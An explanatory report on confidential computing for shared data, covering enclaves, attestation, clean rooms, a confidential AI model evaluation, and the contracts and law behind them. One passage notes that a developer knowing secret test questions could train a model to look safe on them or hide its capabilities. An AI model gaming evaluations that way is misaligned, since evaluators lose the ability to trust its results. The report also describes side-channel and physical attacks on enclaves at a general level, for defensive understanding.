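# Contracts, Courts and Confidential Computing: What Protects Shared Data, and What Could Replace the Law Between States

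## What is a confidential computing arrangement, and who might misuse the data in it?

Confidential computing means processing data inside an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. An enclave is a hardware-isolated, encrypted area of a processor that shields data from whoever operates the machine. Encryption can protect data on a disk or crossing a network, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt the data to work on it, and anyone who controls the computer can then read it. An enclave prevents most of this exposure, so organisations can compute jointly on secrets that none of them will hand over. Microsoft gives the example of Scotiabank, which looked for signs of human trafficking in money flows across several banks. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports on a service that tests medical AI models on patient data without exposing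 either the data or the model's code.

Hardware provides only part of the protection. The same organisations also sign contracts and audit one another, and if something goes wrong they can complain to a regulator or sue. It is hard to tell how much each safeguard contributes while all of them are in place. Each one's contribution matters a great deal once another is missing, as when the parties are rival states and neither will accept the other's courts.

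### Clean rooms, with and without enclaves

A clean room is a service in which two or more parties analyse combined data under rules that limit what each can see and take out. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, gives the example of a newspaper and a grocery store that match the newspaper's subscribers against the store's sales to learn whether an advertisement worked. With the right rules, each can learn the result without obtaining the other's customer list.

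That definition doesn't require special hardware, and many clean rooms use no enclave. Massey (2024), in a primer for the Future of Privacy Forum, sorts clean rooms into four kinds. The simplest, now rare, has no technical protection and relies on a contract. The parties pool everything in one database, run the agreed analysis and then give up their access. A much more common kind also pools raw data but adds filters, such as a cap on the number of queries or a rule that results come back only as totals. Other clean rooms specialise in matching customer identities, and a few use cryptography built for one task. Enclaves are one of five techniques that Massey describes as building blocks.

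AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes its clean room service as one that participants trust to hold their data and enforce their rules, with optional encryption during processing. The FTC warns that clean room services often start by giving both parties full access to all the data, but according to AWS's current documentation, nobody can query a table until its owner has attached a rule to it.

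Without an enclave, participants rely on the provider's software controls and on contracts, whereas with one they rely on hardware and contracts, according to NAI's *A Primer on Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (2025), written for the advertising industry. The main contract is often a data use agreement, which states who may use the shared data, for what purpose, and what happens after a breach. American health researchers, for instance, use such agreements to share records stripped of certain patient identifiers (Adams, Gray and colleagues, *Confidential Computing and Privacy*, 2024).

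### How an enclave proves what it is running

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of chip makers, cloud companies and software firms, defines an enclave by three properties in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). Unauthorised parties cannot view the data in use, change it, or change the code that works on it. These parties can include the owner of the machine.

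*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), an account of a confidential test of a Google model, explains how the hardware works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. An administrator who inspects the memory sees only scrambled data.

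A distant party cannot see what the machine is doing, so it needs evidence of what software the enclave is running. Attestation provides this evidence in a signed report that can be traced to the chip maker's keys. As each layer of software loads, the layer below computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the program changes. The distant party sends the machine a random number, and the chip signs the fingerprints together with that number, which shows that the report is new. The party then checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects, and sends its data only if both checks pass. It can tell what a fingerprint stands for only if anyone can rebuild an identical copy of the software from published source code.

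A matching attestation report identifies the program, but the person relying on it must still decide whether that program is safe. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the internet engineering community's reference vocabulary for attestation. It separates trustworthiness, a quality of the machine, from trust, a choice somebody makes about the machine.

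The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) counts a protected machine as confidential computing only if someone verifies its attestation. It places clean rooms for competitors at the strictest of its three levels, where the fingerprint covers the application itself and nobody can log in to the machine.

### A developer, an evaluator and the two companies between them

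Suppose an AI developer holds secret model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. An evaluator, perhaps a government institute, holds secret test questions. A cloud company operates the machine and so has physical control of it. A chip maker vouches for the processor.

The developer guards the model's weights because they cost a great deal to develop and may have dangerous uses. The evaluator guards its test questions because, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out, a developer that knew them could train its model to behave safely on exactly those questions, or to hide what it can do. Without an enclave, either the developer has to risk sending the weights to the evaluator, or the evaluator has to risk sending the questions to the developer.

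With one, the test runs roughly as follows, in the procedure that Trask and colleagues set out:

1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its questions and scoring code. They agree to work together and settle the legal terms.
2. One of them rents a machine from the cloud company and starts an enclave on it. This gives the renter a single privilege over the other participant, the power to switch the enclave off.
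3. Each participant separately asks the enclave for an attestation report and checks it against the chip maker's certificates and the expected software.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each can upload a dummy version of its model or test for the other to practise on.
5. The developer uploads the weights and its code, and the evaluator uploads the questions and its code, over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave. Either may black out parts of its code that contain trade secrets.
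6. Each reads the other's code and approves or refuses it. For the blacked-out parts, software in the enclave confirms that they use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both of them, as they chose beforehand.

The evaluator gets the results without seeing the weights, and the developer may get the score but never sees the questions. The cloud company is paid to handle data it cannot read. The chip maker supplies the certificate and receives nothing from the test. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review, both done by people, have replaced computing as the slow part.

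### Five ways a secret can escape

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concludes that confidential computing is not enough on its own to secure an entire system. In the example, a secret can get out in five ways.

A participant can misuse results it was allowed to have. Suppose the agreement lets the evaluator see the model's answers. Once those answers are on an ordinary computer outside the enclave, the chip can't stop the evaluator from passing them to a competitor of the developer, or from publishing a weakness it had promised to report privately.

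Approved code can reveal too much. Most obviously, a scoring program could copy the weights into its output, which the review in step 6 is meant to catch. Outputs that look harmless can also leak data. AWS describes a table in which a scrambled code replaces the name of each US state. The codes are unreadable, but the most common one is almost certainly California and the next is Texas. Massey notes that someone who runs the same query before and after the data changes may be able to infer what changed. Bugs in the code can also expose data, because an enclave protects a program from outside threats but not from its own flaws.

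The cloud company holding the data, or a single employee, can misuse it. *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a draft from the American research organisation MITRE, assumes an insider with full control of the host software, the network and the disks, and relies on the enclave to protect the data even then. It leaves out physical attacks because it assumes the cloud company's own physical security deals with them, which is awkward when the company itself may be the attacker. The Confidential Computing Consortium, in its 2022 analysis, expects enclaves to withstand cruder physical attacks as well, such as eavesdropping on the wires to the memory, but not long invasive work on the chip. The same analysis describes an attack that gets a secret key without breaking the encryption. A program handles the key digit by digit, doubling a number for each 0 and doubling and then adding for each 1. Adding draws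 extra power, so a person measuring the chip's electricity use can read off the key.

Attestation can fail if the chip maker's keys are stolen or its design is flawed. A thief who obtained a chip's secret keys could sign a report for a machine that was not an enclave, and the evaluator would find the report valid and upload the questions. MITRE accepts that attestation cannot catch forged measurements if the chip is compromised, because the checker sees only what the hardware reports. Trask and colleagues rely on incentives. They argue that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat the system, so a customer who thinks that unlikely can rely on it. This seems reasonable between commercial firms, but the argument is weaker for a stolen key or a design flaw than for deliberate betrayal, because neither requires collusion.

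Finally, a government can compel one of the parties to hand over data, which is known as compelled disclosure. Adams and colleagues think a cloud company probably could not produce data from inside an enclave except through the attestation process. But an enclave does not stop the data's owner from answering a legal order, so a court could tell the developer to produce the weights from its own storage. A third party could also coerce an attestation service into passing a machine it should have failed, and MITRE includes such a service in its list of adversaries. The Consortium says confidential computing aims to make attacks by a machine's operator no longer "economically or logically viable", but adds that nation states may weigh those considerations differently.

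### What the law can do afterwards

A legal backstop is the set of consequences the law can impose on a party after it has misused a secret. Much of its value lies in deterring misuse beforehand. For example, a cloud engineer who could copy a model's weights leaves them alone because she expects to be fired and prosecuted if she takes them. But a heavy penalty that nobody expects to face deters very little, so it helps to distinguish between preventing misuse, detecting it, punishing it and compensating for it.

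Prevention makes misuse impossible or too expensive to be worth trying. Examples include memory encryption, which protects the data from the curious engineer, and the evaluator's refusal to upload anything until the attestation matches.

Detection means finding out that misuse happened and, ideally, who did it. Attestation is of limited help because it mainly covers the software as it stood at launch. The Confidential Computing Consortium acknowledges in its 2026 paper that attestation will not reveal a successful break-in after that point. No one can force a compromised machine to report its own breach, so MITRE's framework treats a missed check-in as a failure. Leaked test questions are even harder to trace, because the main sign of a leak is that a model scores well. Xu and colleagues, whose work Trask and colleagues cite, found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the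 31 models they examined. Such evidence can show that questions reached the training data, but not who let them in or whether it was deliberate.

Punishment leaves the wrongdoer worse off, while compensation makes up for the injured party's loss. Both depend on detection, and one can happen without the other. If a regulator fines the developer for training on the evaluator's questions, the money goes to the state and the evaluator is no better off. If a court awards damages, the evaluator can pay for a new set of questions, which nearly makes up for the loss. Damages can't do the same for a developer whose weights have leaked, because the leaked copy can't be recovered with money.

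## What do the contracts behind a clean room promise?

An injured party can normally sue for breach of contract only if it has a contract with whoever broke the promise. A clean room can involve half a dozen organisations, and many of them have signed nothing with one another. The owner of a secret may therefore have no contract with the party best placed to steal it.

### Who has a contract with whom

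In the example of the AI developer and the evaluator, only one of them rents the machine. If the developer rents it, the developer accepts the cloud company's standard terms, but the evaluator may send its test questions to the machine without signing anything with the cloud company. The cloud company also has a supply contract with the chip maker, which neither the developer nor the evaluator has signed.

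If an engineer at the cloud company steals the questions, the evaluator suffers the loss, but the developer holds the contract with the cloud company. If that company is AWS, the evaluator can't rely on the developer's contract, because AWS's Customer Agreement (2026) gives outsiders no rights except under its indemnity clause, which mainly protects AWS and the companies and people connected with it.

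The evaluator could still bring a claim that needs no contract, such as one for theft of trade secrets, but the developer might then have to pay. Under section 7.1, a customer must cover AWS's losses from third-party claims about the customer's use of the service, including any activity under its account, and the agreement's liability cap does not limit this duty. An arbitrator might well refuse to make the developer pay for a theft by an AWS engineer, but the standard wording makes an express exception for serious fault by AWS only in a few jurisdictions, including the European Union.

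AWS's clean room service closes part of this gap, because every participant has its own agreement with AWS. But section 92.4 of the AWS Service Terms leaves the participants' dealings with each other to separate terms between them "(if any)". Two companies can therefore combine their customer records in an AWS clean room without having promised each other anything. Each has promised AWS not to use the service to identify people, but neither can enforce the other's promise, because the agreement gives outsiders no rights. AWS can suspend an offender's account, but it doesn't have to.

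In some clean rooms, a software provider sits between the participants and the cloud company. IAB's *Data Clean Rooms* (2025), a legal guide from the online advertising industry's trade body, distinguishes the companies that contribute data, the provider that supplies the query software, and the users who run queries and may contribute no data. The provider may run its software on a cloud such as AWS. A participant then has a contract with the provider, which has its own contract with AWS, but the participant may have no contract with AWS.

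Resellers have a similar effect. Under AWS's terms (2020) for American federal agencies that bought its services through a reseller, the agency's agreement with the reseller governed its use of the services, and AWS's own service level agreements did not apply. The European Commission notes in a rule on subcontracting that technology services for financial firms often depend on a complex chain of subcontractors.

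| Parties | Usual contract | Position of an injured participant |
|---|---|---|
| Two participants | A data use agreement, if they sign one | It can sue the other for misuse of data or results. Without an agreement, it needs a claim outside contract. |
| Participant and cloud company | The cloud company's standard terms, accepted by the account holder | The account holder can claim up to the cap. A participant without an account may have no contract claim. |
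| Participant and separate clean room provider | The provider's terms | It can sue the provider, but usually not the cloud company beneath it. |
| Participant and chip maker | Usually none | It has no contract claim if the chip is flawed or the maker's keys leak. |
| Cloud company and chip maker | A supply contract | Only the cloud company can enforce it. |
| Cloud company and its engineers | Employment contracts | The cloud company can dismiss or sue an engineer, but the participant can't enforce the engineer's promises. |

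The chip maker is the least exposed to contract claims, although attestation depends on its keys. A chip maker that licenses software to AWS might try to invoke the liability cap in the Customer Agreement, which also covers AWS's licensors. The agreement's clause denying rights to third parties could defeat that argument.

### The clauses of a data use agreement

The agreement between participants has to cover whatever the operator's terms leave out. Oklahoma State University's *DUA Toolkit*, a guide for health researchers, divides a data use agreement into permissions, which set out who may use the data and for what, and assurances, which are the recipient's promises about its conduct. American health privacy law sets a minimum for both in *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, available in the eCFR, the US government's online collection of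 federal rules.

The minimum applies to a limited data set, patient records without 16 kinds of direct identifier, such as names, street addresses and telephone numbers. Towns, zip codes and dates of treatment can stay, so a determined recipient might still identify a patient. A hospital or insurer may share such records only for research, public health or health care operations, and only under a data use agreement. Saint Louis University's *Limited Data Sets and Data Use Agreements* (2016) lists much the same terms for its researchers and adds that a hospital can use these agreements with its own staff.

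The agreement must state what the data may be used for and who may receive or use it. In the AI test, a purpose clause could let the evaluator use the model's answers to judge the model's safety but forbid sharing them with a competitor, which the hardware can't prevent.

The recipient must also promise not to identify the people in the records or contact them. AWS's ban on identifying people is weaker in one respect, because the data's contributor can waive it. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is a ban on reconstructing the weights. AWS imposes such a ban on users of its own AI services, but a developer that brings its model to a clean room would need to write one into its agreement with the evaluator.

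The recipient may also pass the data on to others. Under the US rule, it must ensure that any agent it gives the data to accepts the same restrictions. The hospital may have a contract only with the first recipient, so it needs that recipient to take responsibility for its agents. AWS (2025) accepts this kind of responsibility in the terms for its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud in the EU with EU-based staff. AWS must bind companies that process personal data on its behalf to the same duties, and it is responsible for their breaches.

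Both texts allow disclosure that the law requires. In its European terms, AWS also promises to redirect a government's request to the customer, warn the customer if it legally can, and challenge an order that conflicts with EU law. If it loses the challenge, it will hand over the minimum needed to comply.

The US rule requires the recipient to report any forbidden use or disclosure "of which it becomes aware", but sets no deadline. It requires appropriate safeguards, but does not expressly require the recipient to look for breaches. AWS promises its European customers notice "without undue delay", but only after it becomes aware of an incident, which it defines as a breach of its own security. If a participant misuses results it was entitled to download, AWS has no duty under this clause to tell anyone.

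The sharing hospital must also take reasonable steps to end any pattern of serious breaches it knows of. If those steps fail, it must stop sharing and report the problem to the US health secretary.

The required terms don't include a right to inspect, a promise of deletion or agreed compensation, so a hospital that wants these has to negotiate for them. It may also need a second kind of contract, with a company that handles identifiable records on its behalf, for instance to strip out the identifiers. HHS, the US health department, allows the hospital to combine the two contracts in one document.

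A deletion clause requires the recipient to erase the data when the project ends, and often to certify in writing that it has done so. The certificate puts the recipient's claim on record, which helps the owner if a copy turns up later, but it can't prove that no copy survives. AWS's European terms let customers delete their data up to 90 days after the contract ends, but the deletion clause does not provide for a certificate.

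In July 2026, AWS narrowed what it must do when a participant in one of its clean rooms requests deletion, according to ConductAtlas' *AWS Service Terms* (2026), a record from a service that tracks companies' terms. Under the older terms, a request from any participant obliged AWS to delete every participant's content from the shared dataset. A request now ends access to the content concerned or removes it from intermediate tables, and AWS leaves the details to its documentation. This keeps the other participants from losing their work when one withdraws, but the withdrawing participant cannot tell from the terms alone what will be removed. Neither version covers results that another participant has already downloaded.

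An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, usually from claims by outsiders. If a recipient leaks patient records and the patients sue the hospital, an indemnity from the recipient requires it to pay the hospital's losses. AWS's Customer Agreement includes no such indemnity for customers whose data leaks. AWS promises to defend them only against claims that its services infringe someone's intellectual property.

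The participants can also agree to cap liability, with exceptions for some breaches, such as deliberate misuse. A low cap can make the rest of the contract nearly worthless to the owner of a valuable secret. If the recipient of a $20 million dataset has capped its liability at $1 million, the owner bears at least $19 million of a total loss, even when the breach is clear.

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. If a secret has not yet spread, an injunction can be worth more than damages, so a data owner may ask the other side to agree in advance that a breach would justify one. AWS's American terms send most disputes to arbitration but let either side ask a court to stop misuse of intellectual property. A dataset might not qualify as intellectual property. The Indian terms also cover "other proprietary rights", which leaves less room for dispute on that point.

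A governing-law clause sets which law applies to a contract. Participants in the same clean room can have operator contracts under different laws, because AWS assigns each customer to a regional company based on the customer's country. AWS added a rule in August 2026 that places customers without a valid tax number, billing address or payment method in the country of their contact address, according to ConductAtlas' *AWS Customer Agreement* (2026). In a dispute with AWS, a developer in California would arbitrate under the American Arbitration Association's rules, while an evaluator in Brazil would arbitrate in São Paulo under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules.

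Arbitration replaces the court with a private decision-maker, whose ruling courts have only limited power to review. Under AWS's American terms, an arbitrator can award the same remedies as a court, but each customer must bring its claim alone, so two American participants injured by the same theft could not combine their claims. In Australia, Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico and several other countries, the parties must also keep the existence of the arbitration secret. Other customers may then never learn that anyone accused the operator, which weakens the deterrent. Customers in the EU go to court instead.

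### What AWS promises about the data

AWS promises not to access or use a customer's content except to run the service or comply with the law. It also promises "reasonable and appropriate measures" designed to help the customer secure that content. The customer is responsible for configuring the service properly and taking its own precautions, which might include encryption.

In Section 8, AWS provides the service "as is" and disclaims any warranty that content will be secure. AWS therefore promises a reasonable effort but doesn't guarantee the result. A customer whose data leaked would probably have to show that AWS's measures were inadequate, and AWS would hold most of the evidence.

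Section 96 of the Service Terms is firmer. It covers the Nitro System, the technology beneath many of the machines AWS rents out. In it, AWS states that its personnel "do not have access" to customers' content on these machines and have no technical means of getting it. Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge* reprints AWS's announcement that it had added this claim to its Service Terms, supported by an analysis from the security firm NCC Group. In its technical documentation, AWS says that the system has no mechanism for anyone to log in to the underlying machine or read a customer's memory. Maintenance staff can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

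The move from documentation to contract matters because the Customer Agreement replaces earlier statements by AWS on the same subject, so a technical web page alone might have no contractual force. Section 96 also has a good chance of surviving the "as is" clause, because the Service Terms prevail where they conflict with the Customer Agreement. If an AWS engineer turned out to have a means of access, the customer could argue that AWS had broken its contract, without having to show that AWS's security was unreasonable.

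Even if the customer won that argument, the ordinary liability cap would presumably apply, because Section 96 does not set any compensation. The section also covers only access by AWS's own staff, so an outside thief or another participant could take the data without making the statement untrue.

AWS gives customers of its European Sovereign Cloud somewhat stronger wording. It "represents and warrants" that only EU residents or citizens who work for its EU companies operate the service. It also states that personnel outside the EU have no technical means of reaching customers' content.

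AWS can change its standard terms at any time by posting a new version, and customers accept the changes by continuing to use the service. In one May 2026 update, ConductAtlas counted 39 additions, 15 removals and 52 modifications across 309 sentences. ConductAtlas lists no change to liability among the August 2026 revisions. Two participants can keep their own agreement unchanged for the life of a project, but AWS's promises to them may change partway through unless they have negotiated better terms.

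The promises also depend on which company runs the machines. In Beijing, the Chinese company Sinnet offers Amazon's services under its own terms. These exclude labels, access rules and permissions from the definition of customer content, and Sinnet recommends that customers put nothing confidential in those fields. That could matter in a clean room, where a table's name might reveal an unannounced drug trial and a permission might show which rival was taking part. AWS's European terms give this kind of information more protection, with a promise to keep it in the EU unless the customer instructs otherwise or a binding government order requires a transfer.

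### What a customer could recover for a $20 million loss

Section 9.2 of the AWS Customer Agreement caps AWS's total liability at the amount the customer paid for the services that gave rise to the liability, in the 12 months before it arose. If a customer paid $60,000 for those services in that period and then lost data worth $20 million through AWS's fault, it could normally recover at most $60,000, or 0.3 per cent of its loss.

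| Circumstances | Most the customer could recover under the contract |
|---|---|
| All $60,000 went on the service at fault | $60,000 |
| Only $12,000 went on the service at fault | $12,000 |
| The whole loss consists of the data's value or lost profits | Nothing |
| An EU customer proves gross negligence or wilful misconduct by AWS | No contractual limit |

The customer might well get less than $60,000. The cap counts only payments for the service at fault, and a company that spends $60,000 a year with AWS may use a dozen services. More importantly, section 9.1 excludes some losses, including indirect losses, lost profits and "the value of your content", which here is the $20 million. The customer might be able to claim only the cost of investigating the leak, and AWS could argue that this too was an indirect loss.

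AWS could also point to the service level agreement for its clean rooms, which makes service credits the customer's only remedy for downtime, non-performance or any "other failure by us to provide" the service, unless the main agreement provides otherwise (AWS, 2025). The credits are a percentage of one month's charges, and the customer can normally use them only against future clean room bills. If the customer had spent the whole $60,000 on clean rooms in equal monthly payments, the largest credit would be $5,000. A leak that caused no downtime would earn no credit. The customer could argue that leaking data is different from failing to provide a service. This seems the better reading, but the customer would have to win that argument before this clause stopped limiting it to credits.

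An EU customer that can prove gross negligence or wilful misconduct is in a much better position, because AWS then gives up both the cap and the exclusions. If a rogue engineer stole the data, the two sides might still argue over whether the engineer's misconduct counted as AWS's own. Elsewhere, the cap applies unless local law forbids it. In Japan, for instance, if the cap violates public policy, AWS's terms raise it only as far as needed to comply.

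Operators have commercial reasons for such caps. A fee of $60,000 can't pay for insurance against many losses of $20 million, and an operator that promises not to look at its customers' data has little idea what the data are worth. But the risk of paying $60,000 will hardly influence a company of Amazon's size. The fear of losing customers after a public breach probably does more to keep it careful.

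AWS's cap does not limit what participants owe each other. If the other participant misused the data and their agreement had no cap, the owner could claim the full $20 million from that participant, but would recover only what a court awarded and the participant could pay. If the operator was at fault, an agreement between participants would not raise the operator's cap.

### Why operators offer audit reports instead of inspections

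An audit right lets one party inspect how another handles its data. Two participants can negotiate one fairly easily. For example, the evaluator might agree to let the developer send a security specialist to its office once a year to check where the model's answers are stored and who has opened them.

Large operators usually offer reports instead. Under the European terms, AWS hires outside auditors at least once a year to check its security, including that of its data centres. AWS chooses and pays the auditors, and customers can read the report after signing a confidentiality agreement. AWS also lets customers download its security certificates and audit reports from a portal. It gives customers who have their own questions a standard security questionnaire that it has already filled in.

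Under the European terms, the customer exercises its right to an audit by "instructing AWS" to carry out the audit that AWS already arranges. A customer that wants something else can ask for it in writing, and may end the contract if AWS refuses. This sanction is real for a customer that can easily move its data but weak for a company that has built its systems around AWS.

Operators have practical reasons for this. A cloud company serves many customers, often on shared equipment, and could not easily let each of them visit. Every visitor to a data centre is also a small security risk to everyone else whose data are there. A shared report avoids both problems and costs each customer very little. But it describes the operator's controls in general, so the evaluator normally cannot use it to find out whether someone copied its questions on a particular date. The auditor also depends on the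 operator for future work.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), usually called DORA, requires more from contracts for the technology that banks, insurers and other financial firms depend on. Advisera's *Article 30* reproduces the required terms. When a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". The bank can use its own staff or appoint someone else, and its regulator has the same rights. They can copy important documents on site, and the provider may not use other contract terms to obstruct these rights.

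Even DORA makes some allowance for shared equipment. If an inspection would affect other clients' rights, the bank and the provider can agree on another form of assurance. The smallest financial firms can agree with the provider to have an independent party, appointed by the provider, carry out the inspection. Under either exception, a firm could end up relying on something like the standard audit report.

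The word "unrestricted" has already caused difficulty. In November 2024 someone asked the EU authorities how a telecoms company could comply when Finnish law forbids it from giving customers access to certain communications data. EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, rejected the question because its question-and-answer service does not consider challenges to the law itself (*DORA 134*).

DORA also requires contracts to cover data locations, confidentiality, help after an incident and the return of data if the provider fails. Article 30 does not require minimum compensation. A bank could therefore use its right to inspect its cloud provider, find the fault that leaked its data, and still have its compensation capped at 12 months' fees.

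## Which risks does the hardware remove, and which are left to the law?

When an operator's contract caps compensation at a year's fees, its customers have good reason to prefer hardware that prevents theft. An enclave makes it much harder for the operator's staff to read data through software, and it lets participants check which program will handle their secrets. It can't control what people do with the results, and someone else must keep intruders away from the machine.

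The table applies this to the five ways a secret can leak. Misuse by the operator has two rows because enclaves resist software access much better than physical tampering.

| Risk | Technical protection | What participants must still trust | Legal rule that covers the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A participant misuses results it was allowed to have | The enclave can limit who receives results and in what form, but has no effect once they leave | The recipient | The data use agreement and trade secret law |
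| Approved code reveals too much | Attestation identifies the code, and participants can review it first | The reviewers, and the authors of any code that nobody else could read | The data use agreement, especially any promise about what the code does |
| The operator's staff read data through software | Isolation and memory encryption | The chip, and any software the operator supplies inside the enclave | The operator's terms, up to the cap, and laws against computer misuse |
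| Someone tampers with the machine | Very little against active tampering | Whoever has physical control of the machine | Employment contracts and criminal law |
| Someone steals the chip maker's keys, or the chip has a flaw | Updates can repair some flaws | The chip maker and its suppliers | Criminal law against a thief, but usually no contract with the chip maker |
| A government orders disclosure | The operator can't easily read the data, but an owner can still hand over its own copy | The government that can issue the order | Limits on that government's powers, and any promise by the operator to challenge orders |

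### What participants can still do to each other

In the AI test, an enclave could release only the model's final score. The evaluator would then have less to leak, but it could not read the answers to learn why a score was bad. If the evaluator does receive the answers, the developer relies on the data use agreement and on finding out if the evaluator breaks it.

An enclave may also fail to protect one participant's data from the other participant's code. Cloud companies increasingly offer enclaves as confidential virtual machines, each a simulated computer with its own operating system. Such a machine hides its contents from the operator but is designed on the assumption that everything inside it is mutually trusted, as Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*. The evaluator's scoring program may therefore be able to read the developer's weights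 unless something else keeps them apart.

Thijsman's team built a version that runs each participant's code in its own isolated compartment. A document called a commitment manifest lists the participants, the channels through which data may pass, and the permitted outputs. The manifest is part of the attestation evidence, so participants can check it before they upload anything, and nobody can change it while the machine is running. The slowdown ranged from almost nothing, for programs that read their data in order, to a doubling of the running time, for programs that jump around in memory.

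Thijsman and colleagues argue that Microsoft's Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, by contrast, enforce their limits only at the outer edge. Programs inside appear able to see one another's data, and a vote can change the rules later. Thijsman's team has applied for a patent on its own design, so it has an interest in the comparison. Its claim that participants no longer need to trust one another goes too far, because a participant can still misuse an output that the manifest allows.

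Reviewing code beforehand helps only if the reviewer can read it. If the code is secret, attestation shows that a program with a certain fingerprint is running, but not what the program does. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes using two enclaves to address this. One builds the program from its source code and signs a certificate linking the program to that source. The other runs automated security checks on the same source code and signs a certificate of the results. If the fingerprints match, the other participant knows that the running program went through those checks and what the results were, without reading the code.

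Imamura, who works for a confidential computing company, has demonstrated the checking half with a security scanner for Python programs. A developer could run many checks and show only the favorable results, so Imamura recommends that the other participant choose the required checks in advance. Even then, a pass may mean only that a test found no fault in the time allowed. A participant that wants more assurance would need a contractual promise about what the hidden code does.

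### What customers must still trust the cloud company to do

How much an enclave protects against the operator depends on whether the attacker is a malicious administrator or the provider itself. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) considers four kinds of attacker: another customer on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access, and the chip maker or someone in its supply chain. It describes confidential computing as the only hardware protection on the market against a malicious administrator. But it advises customers not to rely on the technology if they think the provider itself may be hostile, because the technology has too many known weaknesses to guard against.

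Switzerland's national cybersecurity centre (NCSC) is more optimistic. It reasons in its *Technology brief* (2025) that a cloud provider that cannot access the data or code is not responsible if someone compromises them. An operator could use this argument to defend itself against a claim, but it assumes that the enclave works as intended and that the operator supplies none of the software inside it.

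In practice, operators often supply some of that software. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025) examined five confidential computing services from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. None let customers check all the software they depended on, so customers had to trust the cloud company as well as the chip maker. Much of the problem was in the firmware, the first software that runs when a machine starts.

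| Service | What customers could check | What they had to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Azure virtual machines (AMD chips) | Which operating system had started, if they trusted Microsoft's software to record it | Microsoft's closed-source layer between the customer's system and the chip |
| Azure containers (AMD chips) | The rules on which programs could run | The closed-source system that enforced those rules |
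| AWS virtual machines (AMD chips) | The firmware, which anyone could rebuild from public source code | The operating system, which AWS modified with a closed-source tool before launch |
| Google virtual machines (AMD chips) | That the firmware matched a fingerprint published by Google | The closed-source firmware, and an operating system that the report did not cover |
| Google virtual machines (Intel chips) | That the firmware matched Google's fingerprint, and a record of the operating system | The closed-source firmware, which also made the record |

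The study left out Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, because Amazon both makes the hardware and runs the cloud, so a customer still has to trust Amazon.

These findings date from early 2025, and some details have changed. Microsoft has published the source code of its intermediate layer. But outsiders still can't confirm that its machines run the published code, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. The post's author works at Ritual, which is building a blockchain on enclaves.

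Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that, strictly speaking, these shortcomings make the services superfluous. This follows if the customer distrusts the whole cloud company, but it seems too strong if the worry is a single engineer acting alone, who would find encrypted memory much harder to read than ordinary memory. ANSSI recommends switching the protection on for roughly this reason, as one layer among several. Four of the study's nine authors work for a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, which sells its own cloud services, but the faults they list are specific enough for others to check.

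The gap matters most where someone has assumed there isn't one. Gematik, which sets Germany's digital health standards, requires confidential computing for electronic patient records and wants it to be technically impossible for the hosting company to access the cryptographic keys.

Customers can also undo the protection themselves. If a company runs its program in a cloud provider's enclave but leaves the decryption keys in that provider's key storage service, it has to trust the provider again. ANSSI also advises treating "confidential services" that a provider runs on its customers' behalf with the same caution as the ordinary versions, because customers can't meaningfully verify them.

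### Why attestation does not show who has the machine

Custody means physical control of the machine on which an enclave runs. The forum post distinguishes it from isolation and attestation, which people often confuse with it. Isolation keeps other software, including the operator's, out of the enclave, and attestation proves which software is running inside. Chip makers provide both, but a standard attestation report contains no proof of custody, which would show who has the machine and whether they protect it from tampering.

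Attestation can't fill this gap because a chip has the same signing keys wherever it is, so it would produce the same report in a guarded data centre as in a basement. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a genomics firm that processes its customers' data on a reputable cloud. The firm knows where the machines are, but its customers can't confirm this from the attestation report, so they have to trust a cloud company that the report doesn't identify. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) also describes this mismatch.

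Isolation can't fill the gap either, because it works only while the hardware is intact. Researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a machine can defeat attestation, so a valid attestation report no longer proves that the data are safe.

AMD and Intel, the two main makers of server processors, do not promise that their chips will resist such tampering. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix because physical attacks are outside the scope of what its enclaves protect against. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats them as out of scope. Both notices disclaim warranties, and AMD's also disclaims liability for the use of its hardware. Such disclaimers are routine, but they leave a participant with no promise to sue on, though a buyer may have negotiated its own terms.

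The security writer Bruce Schneier objects that enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access (Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). This is a fair complaint about how companies sell the technology. ANSSI notes that providers often present it as equivalent to running a program on one's own premises, even though the chip makers' documents exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise.

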